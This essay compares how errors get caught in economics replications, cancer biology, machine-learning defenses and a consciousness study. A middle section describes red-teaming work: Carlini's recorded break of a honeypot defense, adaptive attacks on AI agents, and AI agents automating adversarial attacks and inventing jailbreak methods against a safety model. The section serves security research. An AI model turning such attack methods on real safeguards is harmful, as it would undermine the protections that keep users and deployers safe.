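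In 2022 Charles Boissel and Adrien Matray published a study of French dividend taxes in the *American Economic Review*. Retraction Watch's *Econ study retracted after researchers find ‘undocumented alterations in the code’* (2023) reports that other researchers found inconsistencies in the posted code, which they said drove the main findings. Matray and Boissel's *Retraction* points out that the code reproduced every published result and that someone independent had confirmed this before publication. The errors were in the code itself. The two authors wrote the retraction notice, but one of them then disputed it. Times Higher Education's *Author contests own retraction note after ‘unintentional errors’* reports that he had asked for a correction instead and for the chance to publish a reply to the critics, and that by his account the editor refused both. The editor answered that it was up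 to the authors to explain why they wrote the notice if they disagreed with the retraction.

The other dispute did more personal damage. Retraction Watch's *Sex pay ban paper earns a retraction* (2026) covers a study of a nationwide ban on paying for sex by an economist named Ciacci. Joop Adema, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Innsbruck, examined the study because its reported effect was so large, and he and his co-authors found no large or statistically significant effect. The paper was retracted after a year of attempts to fix it. Nobody accused Ciacci of misconduct, but he says he lost a promotion and research funding because of the retraction, which he considers unjustified. He also describes a wave of harassment on social media.

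Two cases can't establish a pattern, and people are more likely to report a bitter dispute than a friendly one. Still, these two suggest that it matters whether a challenge ends in a retraction. Because so many retractions involve misconduct, colleagues may suspect it even when the notice cites an honest error. The designers of a broken defense usually face another paper rather than a retraction notice.

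Some errors are also easier to prove than others. Anyone who reruns a successful attack will see the defense fail again, and Herndon's team could show just as clearly that a formula left out five rows. But most of the gap between −0.1% and 2.2% depended on which years to include and how to weight them, and neither side could settle those choices by rechecking the spreadsheet.

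## The Institute for Replication and its replication games

The Institute for Replication, which the economist Abel Brodeur of the University of Ottawa founded in late 2021, recruits critics, gives them a common procedure and sends their findings to the original authors before publishing them. Herndon and his colleagues, by contrast, chose the paper they challenged, asked its authors for the spreadsheet and then argued with them in public. Edward Miguel, one of the institute's co-directors, had already faced a hostile reanalysis of his own work.

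### The deworming dispute

In 2004 Miguel and Michael Kremer published a study of a programme that gave schoolchildren in western Kenya drugs against intestinal worms. Group 1 schools started treatment in March 1998 and Group 2 schools in March 1999, while Group 3 schools received no treatment in either year. Miguel and Kremer reported that treatment raised attendance by about seven percentage points. Infections also fell among untreated children, even in nearby schools, because fewer children were spreading worms.

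3ie, a funder of research on development programmes, later paid for a two-part reanalysis by epidemiologists in London. In the first part, they reran the original analysis and found a coding error. Miguel and Kremer had meant to measure spillovers to all schools between 3 and 6 km away, but their code counted only those among the 12 closest. According to the charity evaluator GiveWell, the correction reduced the estimated effect on infections at that distance from −0.14 to −0.05, which was no longer statistically significant.

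In *Deworming externalities and schooling impacts in Kenya* (2015), Hicks, Kremer and Miguel accepted the correction but not the epidemiologists' conclusion that there was "no evidence of a total effect" on attendance. That total included the corrected 3–6 km estimate, which was so imprecise that its error outweighed the other estimates. The direct effect on treated schools had barely changed.

In the second part, the epidemiologists made their own choices about the analysis. They counted Group 2 as treated from January 1999, two months before it got any drugs. They also analysed the two years separately and, in some versions, gave large and small schools equal weight. They called the evidence on attendance weak, although they had found strong evidence when they combined the years. Hicks and colleagues answered with 32 versions of the analysis, all with positive and significant results. But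 all 32 combined the years, so they couldn't show whether combining them was right.

In a 2015 post for the World Bank, the economist Berk Özler mostly sided with the original authors. He found the January date "almost bizarre" and thought that splitting the data wasted statistical power. But he took seriously the epidemiologists' worry that attendance checks had differed between the groups over time, and the test that Hicks and colleagues used to dismiss it didn't convince him. Hicks and colleagues also ran a comparison that avoided this problem by leaving out Group 2 and comparing the schools that were treated throughout with those that never were. Attendance was still about six points higher in the treated schools.

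The effect on attendance held up fairly well and the more distant spillovers did not, but neither side described the result that way. People on Twitter announced that deworming had been "debunked". The original authors were still answering critics in December 2015, in *Comment on Macartan Humphreys’ and Other Recent Discussions*.

The original authors say in *The Case for Mass Treatment of Intestinal Helminths in Endemic Areas* that they had shared the data and corrected tables with other scholars since 2007. Many apparently used this material for class exercises, but none contacted the authors about the differences or seems to have thought them worth publishing.

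### Why a critic may want a result to fail

In *How to Make Replication the Norm*, Gertler, Galiani and Romero argue that the current system sets authors and replicators against each other. Their survey suggests that economics editors are more likely to publish a replication that overturns a result than one that confirms it. A researcher who spends months on a reanalysis therefore has a reason to hope the original result fails, and the original authors have a reason to expect hostility. The paper cites three cases in which authors responded bitterly, although in two of them the replication had supported the original result.

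Brodeur, Dreber and colleagues (2023) report in *Replication games* that replications of any kind made up less than 1% of the papers in the top 50 economics journals between 2010 and 2020.

Özler explained how a critic with this incentive can make a true result look false. Suppose that an effect is real and that each test has an 80% chance of detecting it. A critic who runs $k$ independent tests will get at least one insignificant result with probability

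$$1-0.8^k,$$

which is 67% for five tests and 89% for ten. Robustness checks on one dataset are not independent, so the real chances are usually lower, but they still rise as the critic adds checks.

Authors can search in the other direction, for a significant result. As a master's student, Brodeur wanted to show that smoking bans reduced smoking. He told Klemin (2025), in *How the Institute for Replication is Making Social Science More Robust*, that he ran 1,000 regressions and 950 showed nothing. The other 50 are about as many as chance alone would produce at the usual 5% threshold. He eventually submitted a thesis that reported no significant effect, then noticed that many highly cited papers reported dramatic effects, often from the same data.

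### How a replication game works

In October 2022 Brodeur announced a workshop in Oslo, expecting a handful of local researchers. In *More than just copying*, an interview with the German economics library ZBW, he recalls that 60 or 70 people registered within about three days, before he had arranged rooms or food. The Institute now runs these events, called replication games, regularly. By late 2025 more than 3,500 researchers had taken part, and its *Games & Events* page now lists 85 games in more than 25 countries.

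Most teams at the replication games rerun and vary the original analysis, usually on the original data, which isn't replication in the strict sense. The teams don't compete either, and Brodeur admits that the name "replication games" was used because it sounded better.

A typical game goes like this:

1. Researchers sign up, from doctoral students to professors, and the organisers put them in teams of three to five people who work in the same subfield.
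2. About three weeks before the event, each team gets a shortlist of around five papers. It chooses one, studies the replication package and plans its checks.
3. The teams meet for a day. They run the authors' code, look for mistakes in it and start on their robustness checks.
4. Each team finishes the work at home and writes a report in a standard format.

Brodeur, Dreber and colleagues give an invented example, a paper on a policy that Texas adopted in 2020. The paper compares Texas with neighbouring states, using survey data from 2018 to 2022. A team might first rerun the analysis, then add more states to the comparison or extend the period to 2015–2023.

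A replication can take longer than the single day of a game. For the 110 papers in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, the Institute's 2026 *Nature* article, teams worked an average of 13 days, though the time varied widely, and their reports averaged 19 pages. Some teams lose much of the day to poor documentation. At a British game described by the UKRN, a network of universities that promotes reproducible research, some teams couldn't get the data or code at all. Others found unlabelled data, or raw and cleaned files without the code that turned one into the other.

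The Institute also recruits some replicators individually, through a board of editors. Brodeur (2024), in *Institute for Replication*, says the Institute planned to pay $5,000 to replicators who take on non-public data or laboratory experiments. The games depend on volunteers, and he tries to make them fun, for example by opening them with a song called "We Will Rock Replicate You".

### What the original authors are told

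The Institute doesn't tell authors that a team is checking their paper until the report is finished, to spare them weeks of worry. Brodeur or another board member reviews the report, mainly for tone and structure, and sends it to them. The authors can suggest changes to the report, and the replicators can suggest changes to the authors' reply. The Institute then publishes the report and the reply together. If the authors don't answer after several attempts to reach them, it publishes the report alone.

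Replicators can remain anonymous, which matters most to junior researchers who find a major error in a senior researcher's work. Replicators are not allowed to check a paper by a friend, a colleague or a recent co-author. When staff at the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank examined their co-workers' papers, the Institute assigned the papers at random.

About 95% of the authors contacted for the *Nature* article responded. Of those, 30% wrote a formal reply, 59% gave informal feedback, and the rest sent only a brief note or said they couldn't respond. Around two-thirds of the replicators said these exchanges improved their reports, for example by clarifying what a variable meant. Some disagreement remained over 23% of the articles.

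Several of the rules also make it harder for teams to search for a failure. Teams have to plan their analysis beforehand and are given guidelines with examples of reasonable checks. The Institute publishes favourable reports too, so a team doesn't need to overturn a result to have its work released.

These rules can't remove judgement from the analysis. The deworming reanalysts had also published a plan, in which they promised to make "a small number of analyses", but Özler still found a long series of choices about weights, years and the definition of treatment, each of which gave them another chance to miss a real effect. The Institute's replicators likewise choose their own checks, and the board member who reads the report is not mainly assessing whether those checks were sensible. The original authors are better placed to object to a bad check, and readers get their objections along with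 the report.

### What happened to 110 papers

The *Nature* article covers 79 papers in economics and 31 in political science, published in 12 leading journals in 2022 and 2023. The teams reproduced 85% of the results, and 72% of the significant estimates survived their robustness checks. The median effect in the reanalyses was 99% of the original. Only three papers had no significant results left.

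The typical effect hardly changed while more than a quarter of the significant estimates failed, partly because significance also depends on precision. An estimate counts as significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. If the original estimate is 10 with a standard error of 5, the ratio is 2 and the result is just significant. If a reanalysis gives 9.9 with a standard error of 5.5, the ratio is 1.8, so the result is no longer significant even though the estimate is only 1% smaller.

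Many individual estimates also rose or fell, which the median doesn't show. About 69% of the new estimates were between half and twice the original, 16% had at least doubled, 9% had shrunk to half or less, and 6% had changed sign.

How well a result held up depended on what the team changed:

| Change to the analysis | Significant estimates that stayed significant with the same sign |
|---|---|
| Main explanatory variable, measured differently | 78% |
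| Control variables | 78% |
| Estimation method | 76% |
| Sample, for example by dropping outliers | 64% |
| Outcome, measured differently | 45% |

The figure for outcomes comes from only 96 estimates, all in economics. When teams added new data, such as a later wave of the same survey, 87% of the significant estimates held up. Adding data in this way is a much easier test than repeating an experiment from the start.

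Among the published results, ratios just above 1.96 were also much more common than ratios just below it, as one would expect if authors or journals had favoured results that barely reached significance. This jump disappeared in the reanalyses. Many of the results that lost significance had probably been close to the threshold, so even a small change could push them below it.

Some teams rewrote the analysis in different statistical software. Of these 23 attempts, three produced major differences from the published results and ten produced minor ones.

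### Experienced teams and favourable papers

The Institute asked six groups of analysts to examine the reanalyses independently and find out what made a paper more or less robust. Their clearest finding was that teams with more coding experience found less robustness. The *Nature* article compares these teams to a detective who notices clues that others miss. If teams with that much experience had checked every paper, the 72% would probably have been lower.

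Less experienced teams were somewhat more likely to choose a paper they doubted, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that experienced researchers picked weaker papers. Experienced researchers may be better at guessing which change will break a result. This is harder to rule out, because the analysts could measure how often estimates failed but not whether each check was fair.

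Only 3.6% of teams told the Institute that they had chosen their paper because they doubted its main results. More common reasons were the paper's methods (45%), the journal (36%) and the time the work would take (about 25%). Replicators may not like to admit that they chose a paper out of suspicion, but such choices seem to have done little to lower the robustness rate.

Other features of the sample probably raised it. The papers come from journals that require data and code, and papers with public data are over-represented. Teams that want to finish quickly may also avoid messy replication packages. Klemin reports that when the Institute checked 17 papers from two issues of the *American Economic Review*, many of the results were not robust. He was writing for one of the Institute's funders, whose only obvious reason to exaggerate the problem is that it helps justify the grant.

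That funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), also hopes to deter authors from hiding weak results. One of its staff, Jordan Dworkin, argues that an author who faces a 50% chance of a check has much less reason to publish only the most favourable of ten analyses. The actual odds are lower, because the Institute's goal in 2023 was to check 25% of the empirical studies in 11 leading journals, and most economics papers appear elsewhere.

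### Data editors

A team can do most of this work in a day only if the data and code are already online. In the 12 journals, the share of papers with a replication package rose from 59% in 2014 to about 90% in 2021 to 2023. Several journals appointed *data editors* during this period, and much of their improvement came within a year of the appointment. A written policy seems to work much better when someone has the job of enforcing it.

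A data editor makes sure the package contains the data, the code and clear instructions. If the authors can't share some of the data, they have to explain how others could get them. At most of the 12 journals, the data editor's team also runs the code and compares the output with the article. Two economics journals, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* and the *Journal of Political Economy*, skip this check, as does the *American Political Science Review*. The *American Journal of Political Science* leaves it to an outside institute.

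Participants in the replication games look for coding errors and run robustness checks. Data editors do neither, so the French dividend study could pass an independent check before publication and still contain errors in its code.

The packages in psychology games are less complete. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes 67 reports on 64 recent articles in a leading psychology journal. When teams started from the authors' final dataset, they could fully reproduce 58% of the articles. The figure fell to 28% when they started from the raw data, often because the teams couldn't reconstruct how the authors had cleaned the data or which participants they had excluded.

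Clear instructions seemed to make a large difference. Teams fully reproduced 87.5% of the articles that came with a clear guide to the files, but only about half of those with an unclear guide or none. However, the groups of articles were small, and researchers who write clear guides may also write better code.

### Data that no rerun can vouch for

The psychologist Dorothy Bishop (2026) warns in *Trust in data* that even a package that runs perfectly can give false confidence, because the data may be flawed or the analysis may not suit the question.

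The Institute has encountered this problem itself, outside the games. In March 2025 it reported on an economics study of an intervention in Bangladesh, and the *European Economic Review* then retracted the paper. Retraction Watch's *Replication probe finds ‘statistically improbable data’ tied to institute in Bangladesh* (2025) describes a wider investigation by the Institute into the organisation that carried out the intervention. The study's author did not respond to Retraction Watch's requests for comment, but had posted a statement on a social media account that has since been deleted.

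## The cost of checking: repeated experiments and re-attacked models

A critic who suspects that the data are wrong usually needs new data, and collecting them is far more expensive than spending a day examining someone else's files. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which ran from 2013 to 2020, kept a record of what it spent. Attacking a released machine learning defense also produces new evidence, and Nicholas Carlini once recorded himself doing it in about two and a half hours.

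### Fifty experiments from 23 papers

The cancer project selected 193 experiments from 53 papers and completed 50, from 23 papers. Errington and colleagues dropped 83 experiments after corresponding with the original authors, and more at each later stage. They stopped some experiments that still looked feasible, because they needed the money for others that were further along.

The project's initial budget was $25,000 per paper. The estimate had risen to $35,750 by the time reviewers were reading the experimental plans, and to $42,017 when laboratory work began. The final cost averaged $52,574 for each of the 29 papers that reached the laboratory, or about $1.5 million in total and roughly $30,500 per completed experiment. These figures exclude the project's own staff, donated supplies and discounts from the laboratories.

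Much of the extra cost came from missing information. To decide how many mice or cell samples they needed, the replicators had to know how large the original effect was and how much the measurements varied. Only four of the 193 experiments had any public data. The original authors supplied raw data for 31 more, summaries for 27, and nothing for the other 131. Where they could, the replicators estimated the missing values from the heights of bars in published graphs.

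Authors were extremely helpful with 26% of the experiments. One group sent its raw data, its tumour cells and the stock numbers of its mice. For 32% of the experiments, authors gave no help or never replied, and some questioned whether replication was worth doing. Larger requests were only slightly less likely to get a helpful answer (a correlation of −0.20), so the amount the replicators asked for explains little of the difference.

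Even a complete plan often failed in the laboratory. Of the 76 experiments the teams started, 51 needed changes, and the teams could make all the changes in only 21 of those. In one study, the team injected mice with tumour cells engineered to glow, and planned to give a drug once the glow reached a set brightness. The mice became ill, but the glow never appeared. The team had to select brighter cells and run a pilot study to find new timings before it could test the drug.

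### SCORE and its thirteen measures of success

SCORE's replications were mostly easier to arrange, because they needed survey answers, online participants or existing datasets instead of mice. Even so, the programme as a whole involved 865 researchers and was funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency, according to the Center for Open Science. Its replication teams started on 198 of the 1,500 eligible papers and finished 164. They could take on only studies that were feasible and that interested someone with the right expertise, so the finished set probably under-represents studies that are hard to repeat.

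In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, 55.1% of claims replicated, or 49.3% if each paper counts once, however many of its claims the teams tested. Small replication samples can't explain most of the failures, because the typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting the original effect if it was as large as reported.

The success rate also depends heavily on what counts as success, and it ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across 13 measures. To see how these measures can disagree, suppose a study of 100 people finds a correlation of 0.25, and a replication with 1,000 people finds 0.10.

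- The new result is statistically significant and in the same direction, so by the usual measure the replication succeeded.
- The 95% confidence interval around the new result runs from about 0.04 to 0.16. The original 0.25 is outside it, so by a stricter measure the replication failed. This is the measure that gave 28.6%.
- Now suppose that the replication had found only 0.05, which is not significant. Pooling the two studies gives about 0.07, which is. The measure that gave 74.8% pools the evidence in this way and would call the replication a success.

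The pooled measure tends to favor the original claim because it includes the original result in the evidence. Effect sizes are more informative than any of the pass rates. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Some shrinkage was likely because the teams tested only positive results, which tend to include lucky overestimates.

A replicator can therefore spend years on a study and still face an argument about what it found.

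### A defense broken in two and a half hours

In 2020 Shawn Shan and colleagues were about to publish a defense based on honeypots, or decoys. They deliberately trained weak spots, called trapdoors, into an image classifier. An attacker searching for a way to fool the model tends to end up at a trapdoor, and a detector recognises the resulting images.

Shan's team shared the code with Carlini (2020), who recorded his screen for *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples*. The recording begins when he first opens the code:

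| Time (hours:minutes) | What Carlini did |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | Looked through the code and set up his tools |
| 0:26 | Wrote a standard attack |
| 0:44 | Confirmed that this attack gave the result reported in the defenders' paper |
| 0:59 | Began adjusting the attack to suit the defense |
| 1:12 | Pushed the detector below chance and checked the images on a clean copy of the code |
| 1:14 | Designed a stronger attack |
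| 2:22 | Reached the final result |

He scored the detector by how often it rated an altered picture as more suspicious than an ordinary one. Guessing would give 0.5. The first successful attack reduced the score to 0.40 and the final one to 0.017, which means the detector nearly always rated the ordinary picture as more suspicious.

The adjustments that first defeated the detector took Carlini only 13 minutes. He had already spent slightly longer confirming that his standard attack matched the published result. Without that match, he could not have trusted any of his later results.

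The recording leaves out any time Carlini spent reading the paper beforehand, and he had already broken many other defenses. He also attacked a basic version of the defense. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) notes that Shan's team had amended the defense in response to the attack.

Florian Tramèr's team took longer to weaken its thirteen defenses the same year. Carlini says he and three colleagues spent two months on them. Even if all four worked full time, that averages less than three weeks of one person's work per defense.

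### What a released model removes

A critic in any field may have to pay for materials, get access to data or code, learn the necessary skills and rule out her own mistakes. Releasing a model with its code almost eliminates the need for the first two.

Cells and mice vary, and someone has to breed, buy or ship them. A copy of a model is identical to the original and costs almost nothing, but the critic still needs a computer to run it. She can run the model to generate her own data instead of asking for the data behind the claim. Tramèr and colleagues could get the code for all thirteen defenses, publicly or on request, although old code can be hard to get running.

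Breaking a defense still takes skill. Carlini thinks people overestimate how much, and calls the work "often a purely mechanical process without much deep thought required". That may be true for him, but the people who designed the thirteen defenses were also specialists. They had the code, the model and good reason to avoid embarrassment, yet they missed attacks that used only well-known tools.

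A successful attack is easy to verify, because anyone can run the altered images through the original model. Tramèr's team offered the designers its code or its images so they could check.

A critic in a laboratory usually refutes a claim by finding no effect, but many mistakes can produce the same result. To guard against objections that it had made such mistakes, Errington's team had other scientists review its plans before the experiments began. The reviews took an average of 19 weeks and didn't prevent the later objections about cell lines.

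Attackers have the same problem when an attack fails. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defense for AI agents, describes trying the automated attacker AutoDojo in one set-up, where it did little better than the original, non-adaptive attacks. The designers left the test out of their main results rather than count it as evidence for their defense, and wrote that a broader evaluation would need other attacks. A released model therefore makes it easy to prove that a defense is weak, but not that it is strong.

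### Models that critics can't download

Companies often let outsiders only send messages to their best models and read the replies, so an attacker can't calculate gradients on those models. She can prepare the attack on a freely available model and hope that it also works on the company's model, as Zhang and colleagues did with the photograph of the death cap. Otherwise she has to keep trying attacks on the company's model and learn from the replies.

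Repeated attempts make a large difference. Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, had language models attack AI agents in 21 scenarios, with each attacker seeing only the agent's responses. Attackers succeeded 0–1% of the time if only their first message counted. A critic who can make only a few queries could easily conclude that the agent is safe.

The company can also change the model or block the critic's account, and then nobody can repeat the attack. If a company hasn't offered a model to the public, outsiders can test it only by invitation.

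Language models can be expensive to attack even when the critic has good access. Milad Nasr's team had to train another language model to write some of its attacks. The team also used a contest for human attackers, which a critic working alone could not have organised quickly. The $20,000 in prizes was less than half of what the cancer project spent on an average paper, but it doesn't include the time of several hundred participants or the cost of running the contest.

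### AI agents as attackers

AI agents can now carry out some adaptive attacks, though Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that such attacks "cannot be automated". The AutoAdvExBench benchmark gives an agent the code of a defense, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it may change them. The agent succeeds if it reduces the model's accuracy to less than half its normal level. The benchmark has 51 real implementations and 24 exercises, which are published defenses rewritten as clean, simple code for teaching.

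The agents did far better on the exercises. In the first version of the study, from March 2025, the agent that was best at the exercises broke 75% of them but about 13% of the real defenses. Another agent broke 21% of the real ones, and Carlini and colleagues tracked where it got stuck:

1. It had to make the defense run on an image in a standard form, and managed this for 31 of the 51.
2. It had to make the gradient available, and managed 22.
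3. It took a single step along the gradient to see whether the direction was useful, which worked for 13.
4. It turned this into a full attack with many steps, which worked for 11.

Half of the agent's 40 failures came at the first step, before it had attacked anything. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, a software library, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version.

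By July 2025 the best combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defenses. In the newer scores from Carlini and colleagues, the improvement was mainly on real code, where Claude Opus 4 scored 30% and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 13%. On the exercises they scored 79% and 75%. These models are now well over a year old, and current ones would probably score higher.

In the March version, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, depending on the model. Someone could try every defense presented at a conference for less than it costs to attend. A person would still need to check the results before they were published as refutations, because some of the benchmark's implementations are simplified or use poor settings.

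Agents have also begun to invent attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), they started with more than 30 existing methods for attacking language models, proposed a new one, tested it within a fixed computing budget and built on the result, with no person involved. Against one openly available safety model, their attacks succeeded up to 80% of the time on a set of dangerous requests, compared with at most 50% for the existing methods. The agents had full access to the model, so they depended on its release as much as a human attacker would.

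### Ten minutes for a reproduction

AI has even more clearly reduced the work of rerunning published analyses. Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, sampled 384 quantitative papers published between 2010 and 2025 in three leading political science journals. Their system uses a language model to find the replication package, repair problems such as broken file paths and decide what to do when the code fails. Ordinary programs, rather than the language model, produce all the numbers and compare each coefficient in the paper's regression tables with the one from the code.

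A paper with a usable package typically took less than ten minutes, and the slowest took about an hour. Xu and others had earlier spent about four years manually reanalysing 67 studies. The new system processed those studies and 25 more within days.

The system fully reproduced 237 of the 251 papers that had usable data and code, or 94%. But 109 of the 384 papers had no package, mostly because they came out before the journals required one, and another 24 depended on restricted data. Missing or restricted files account for 133 of the 147 papers it couldn't fully reproduce. Of the 67 studies in the earlier project, 12 no longer had a public archive, and the system could reproduce them only because the researchers had kept copies.

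This check is narrower than the one a team makes at a replication game. The system ignores figures and doesn't require standard errors to match. Xu and Yang say people still have to judge whether a study's design and measurements make sense.

Other researchers are testing AI on harder versions of the task. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) give agents a paper and its data but not its code, so the agents have to rebuild the analysis from the written description. Agents that can do this could help where authors shared only their data. It is less clear that AI improves on a competent human team. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) takes its title from the result of an experiment in which social scientists checked whether published findings could be reproduced. Such comparisons go out of date quickly as models improve.

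If AI could predict which findings would replicate, critics could spend their money on repeating the doubtful ones. SCORE also tested this, and found that two groups of human forecasters were right 76% and 78% of the time by their best measures, while none of three automated methods was consistently effective. Those methods came from a programme that began in 2019, so newer models may do better, but their forecasts could still only help critics choose which experiments to repeat.

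Even with AI, most of the delay in laboratory replications would remain. An average replication in the cancer project took 197 weeks, including 30 to design the experiments and 24 to analyse the data and write up the results. If AI had reduced both to nothing, 143 weeks would have been left. The experiments took 90 weeks, during which the replicators waited for tumours to grow in mice and sometimes had to start again when none grew.

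## Rival theories of consciousness tested together

Reviewers in the cancer project objected to some cell lines only after a replication had failed. Researchers in an adversarial collaboration try to have such arguments before anyone collects data. In one such collaboration, proponents of two theories of consciousness agreed in advance which results would count against each theory. The project took seven years, and both camps still defend their theories.

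### Origins of the method

In the 1980s the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez got opposite results when they tested whether people work harder towards a goal they have helped to set. Erez found that they did, while Latham found that it made little difference. *It Was Science at Its Best*, a retrospective by the organisational psychology society SIOP, describes how they reviewed each other's studies, with a third psychologist, Edwin Locke, as mediator. They designed four experiments together and published them in 1988. Much of the disagreement came from how experimenters had spoken to people who were simply given a goal. Erez's experimenters had announced it curtly, while Latham's had explained the reason for it. A goal given with an explanation worked about as well as one that people had helped to set.

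The psychologist Daniel Kahneman later popularised the method under the name adversarial collaboration. In 2001 he and Ralph Hertwig published a joint study of a common reasoning error, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. After reading about a politically active woman, many people judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller:

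$$P(A \text{ and } B)\le P(A).$$

Kahneman and Hertwig disagreed about whether the error goes away when the question is how many women out of 100 fit each description, instead of how probable it is. Their paper also gave guidelines for later collaborations. In outline, the procedure is:

1. The two sides look for a result that their theories predict differently, and write down what would count against each theory.
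2. They design the test together, usually with an arbiter whom both trust. They often *preregister* the plan, which means filing it publicly so that nobody can quietly change it later.
3. People with no stake in the outcome collect the data and, ideally, analyse them.
4. The rivals publish together, whatever the result. If they still disagree about what it means, each side explains its view.

### Two theories and three predictions

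The consciousness project is called Cogitate. ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, the team's history of the project, dates its first planning meeting to March 2018. The main results appeared in *Nature* in April 2025, in a paper with the same title.

According to *global neuronal workspace theory*, whose leading proponent is Stanislas Dehaene, people become conscious of something when networks across the brain suddenly amplify the information and broadcast it to one another. Dehaene calls this burst "ignition" and thinks the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a large part in it.

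Giulio Tononi's *integrated information theory* holds that consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself. Its measure of consciousness, phi, is the amount of information in the whole network that cannot be reduced to its parts. Tononi expects the network with the most phi to lie mainly at the back of the brain.

Researchers can't easily test the mathematical core of either theory, so the collaborators tested what each theory implies about particular brain regions (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*). A theorist whose prediction fails can still keep the core and change the claim about the brain.

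| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Which areas hold information about what a person sees? | The prefrontal cortex must hold it | The back of the brain holds it best, and adding the prefrontal cortex gives nothing more |
| What happens while a picture stays on the screen? | The prefrontal cortex responds briefly when the picture appears and again when it disappears | Activity at the back of the brain continues for as long as the picture is there |
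| Which areas become synchronised? | Areas that respond to faces or objects synchronise briefly with the prefrontal cortex | Those areas stay synchronised with the early visual areas, where visual signals first reach the cortex |

### The experiment

The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and made-up symbols that resembled letters. Each picture stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds and faced left, right or forward. In some blocks participants had to spot one particular face and one particular object, so the letters and symbols didn't matter to the task. In other blocks they had to spot a particular letter and symbol instead. This let the researchers separate the brain activity involved in seeing a picture from that involved in doing the task. They also made every picture easy to see, so that neither camp could blame a failed prediction on a weak signal.

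Three methods made up for one another's weaknesses:

- Functional MRI (120 participants) tracks changes in blood oxygen. It shows fairly precisely where the brain is active, but it is slow.
- Magnetoencephalography, or MEG (102 participants), picks up magnetic fields outside the head. Its timing is very good, but signals from one area can appear to come from another.
- Intracranial EEG (34 participants) uses electrodes that doctors have placed inside the skulls of people with epilepsy. It is precise about both place and time, but covers only the spots where patients happen to have electrodes.

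At least two laboratories collected data with each method. For MRI and MEG, the team tuned its analysis on a third of the data and then applied it to the rest.

Ferrante and colleagues write that they kept the theories' proponents away from data collection and analysis. The separation wasn't complete, because ARC-COGITATE lists Melanie Boly both as a proponent of integrated information theory and as the head of a site that recorded from epilepsy patients. Other people made the recordings there, and there is no sign that her role affected the results.

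### Which predictions failed

To find out where the brain holds information about a picture, the team trained a program to tell faces from objects by the pattern of brain activity. The program was right more than 95% of the time with data from electrodes at the back of the brain and about 70% of the time with data from electrodes in the prefrontal cortex, compared with 50% for guessing. These results were consistent with both theories.

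The results for the direction of a face counted much more strongly against workspace theory. The program could identify the direction from the back of the brain with all three methods. From the prefrontal cortex, it did no better than chance with electrodes and was right 35% of the time with MEG, when guessing would give 33%. Even that small advantage may have come from a signal in the back of the brain. The participants could plainly see which way each face was turned, so if the prefrontal cortex broadcasts everything a person is conscious of, it should have held this information too.

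The predictions about timing went worse for workspace theory. Of 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of responses at the start and end. The same analysis found such pairs at 10 electrodes in visual areas, so it could detect them. A later, exploratory search found one prefrontal electrode with two responses, both earlier than predicted.

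Integrated information theory narrowly passed the timing test. At the back of the brain, 25 of 657 electrodes stayed active for as long as the picture was on the screen. But information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, even when the face was shown for longer.

Synchrony is harder to measure. Brain activity rises and falls in waves, and two areas are synchronised if one wave keeps the same lag behind the other. Let $\theta_j$ be the lag on trial $j$, as an angle. The measure that the rivals had agreed on compares the lags for every pair of $N$ trials:

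$$\text{PPC}=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{j=1}^{N-1}\sum_{k=j+1}^{N}\cos(\theta_j-\theta_k).$$

Lags of 10, 20 and 30 degrees on three trials give $(0.985+0.985+0.940)/3\approx 0.97$, which is close to perfect synchrony. Random lags give a value near zero over many trials.

By this measure, neither theory's prediction came true. The synchrony was brief and in slower rhythms than either theory required, and it mostly reflected the areas' shared reaction to a new picture. The team then tried an exploratory measure, which tracks whether the strength of activity in two areas rises and falls together. It showed a brief link between the prefrontal cortex and the areas for faces and objects, at about the time that workspace theory predicts. The links with early visual areas were still too brief for integrated information theory. But the team had only 12 electrodes in those areas, compared with 472 in the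 prefrontal cortex, so this was a much weaker test of integrated information theory than of workspace theory.

Ferrante and colleagues considered the lack of a response when a picture disappeared the most serious problem for workspace theory, and the lack of sustained synchrony the most serious problem for its rival. They declined to pick a winner. Their criteria were lenient, and a prediction could often pass by holding for just one kind of picture, so the failures are more informative than the successes.

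Even a clear win for one theory would have left many competitors. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* mentions a 2022 review that listed 22 biological theories of consciousness and a broader 2024 count of more than 200. Some of these make the same predictions about the front or the back of the brain.

### How the two camps answered

Workspace theorists replied in *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and* that the study had confirmed several of their main predictions, including a burst of activity after a picture appears, whether or not the picture matters to the task. They also objected that every picture was clearly visible, so the experiment couldn't test the difference between what people consciously see and what their brains process unconsciously, which is mainly what their theory is about.

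That fairly describes the experiment's limits, but Dehaene had helped design it and had agreed to the prediction about what would happen when a picture disappeared. The reply also cites synchrony between frontal and visual areas as support, but the measure both camps had chosen in advance did not show it in the form the theory predicted.

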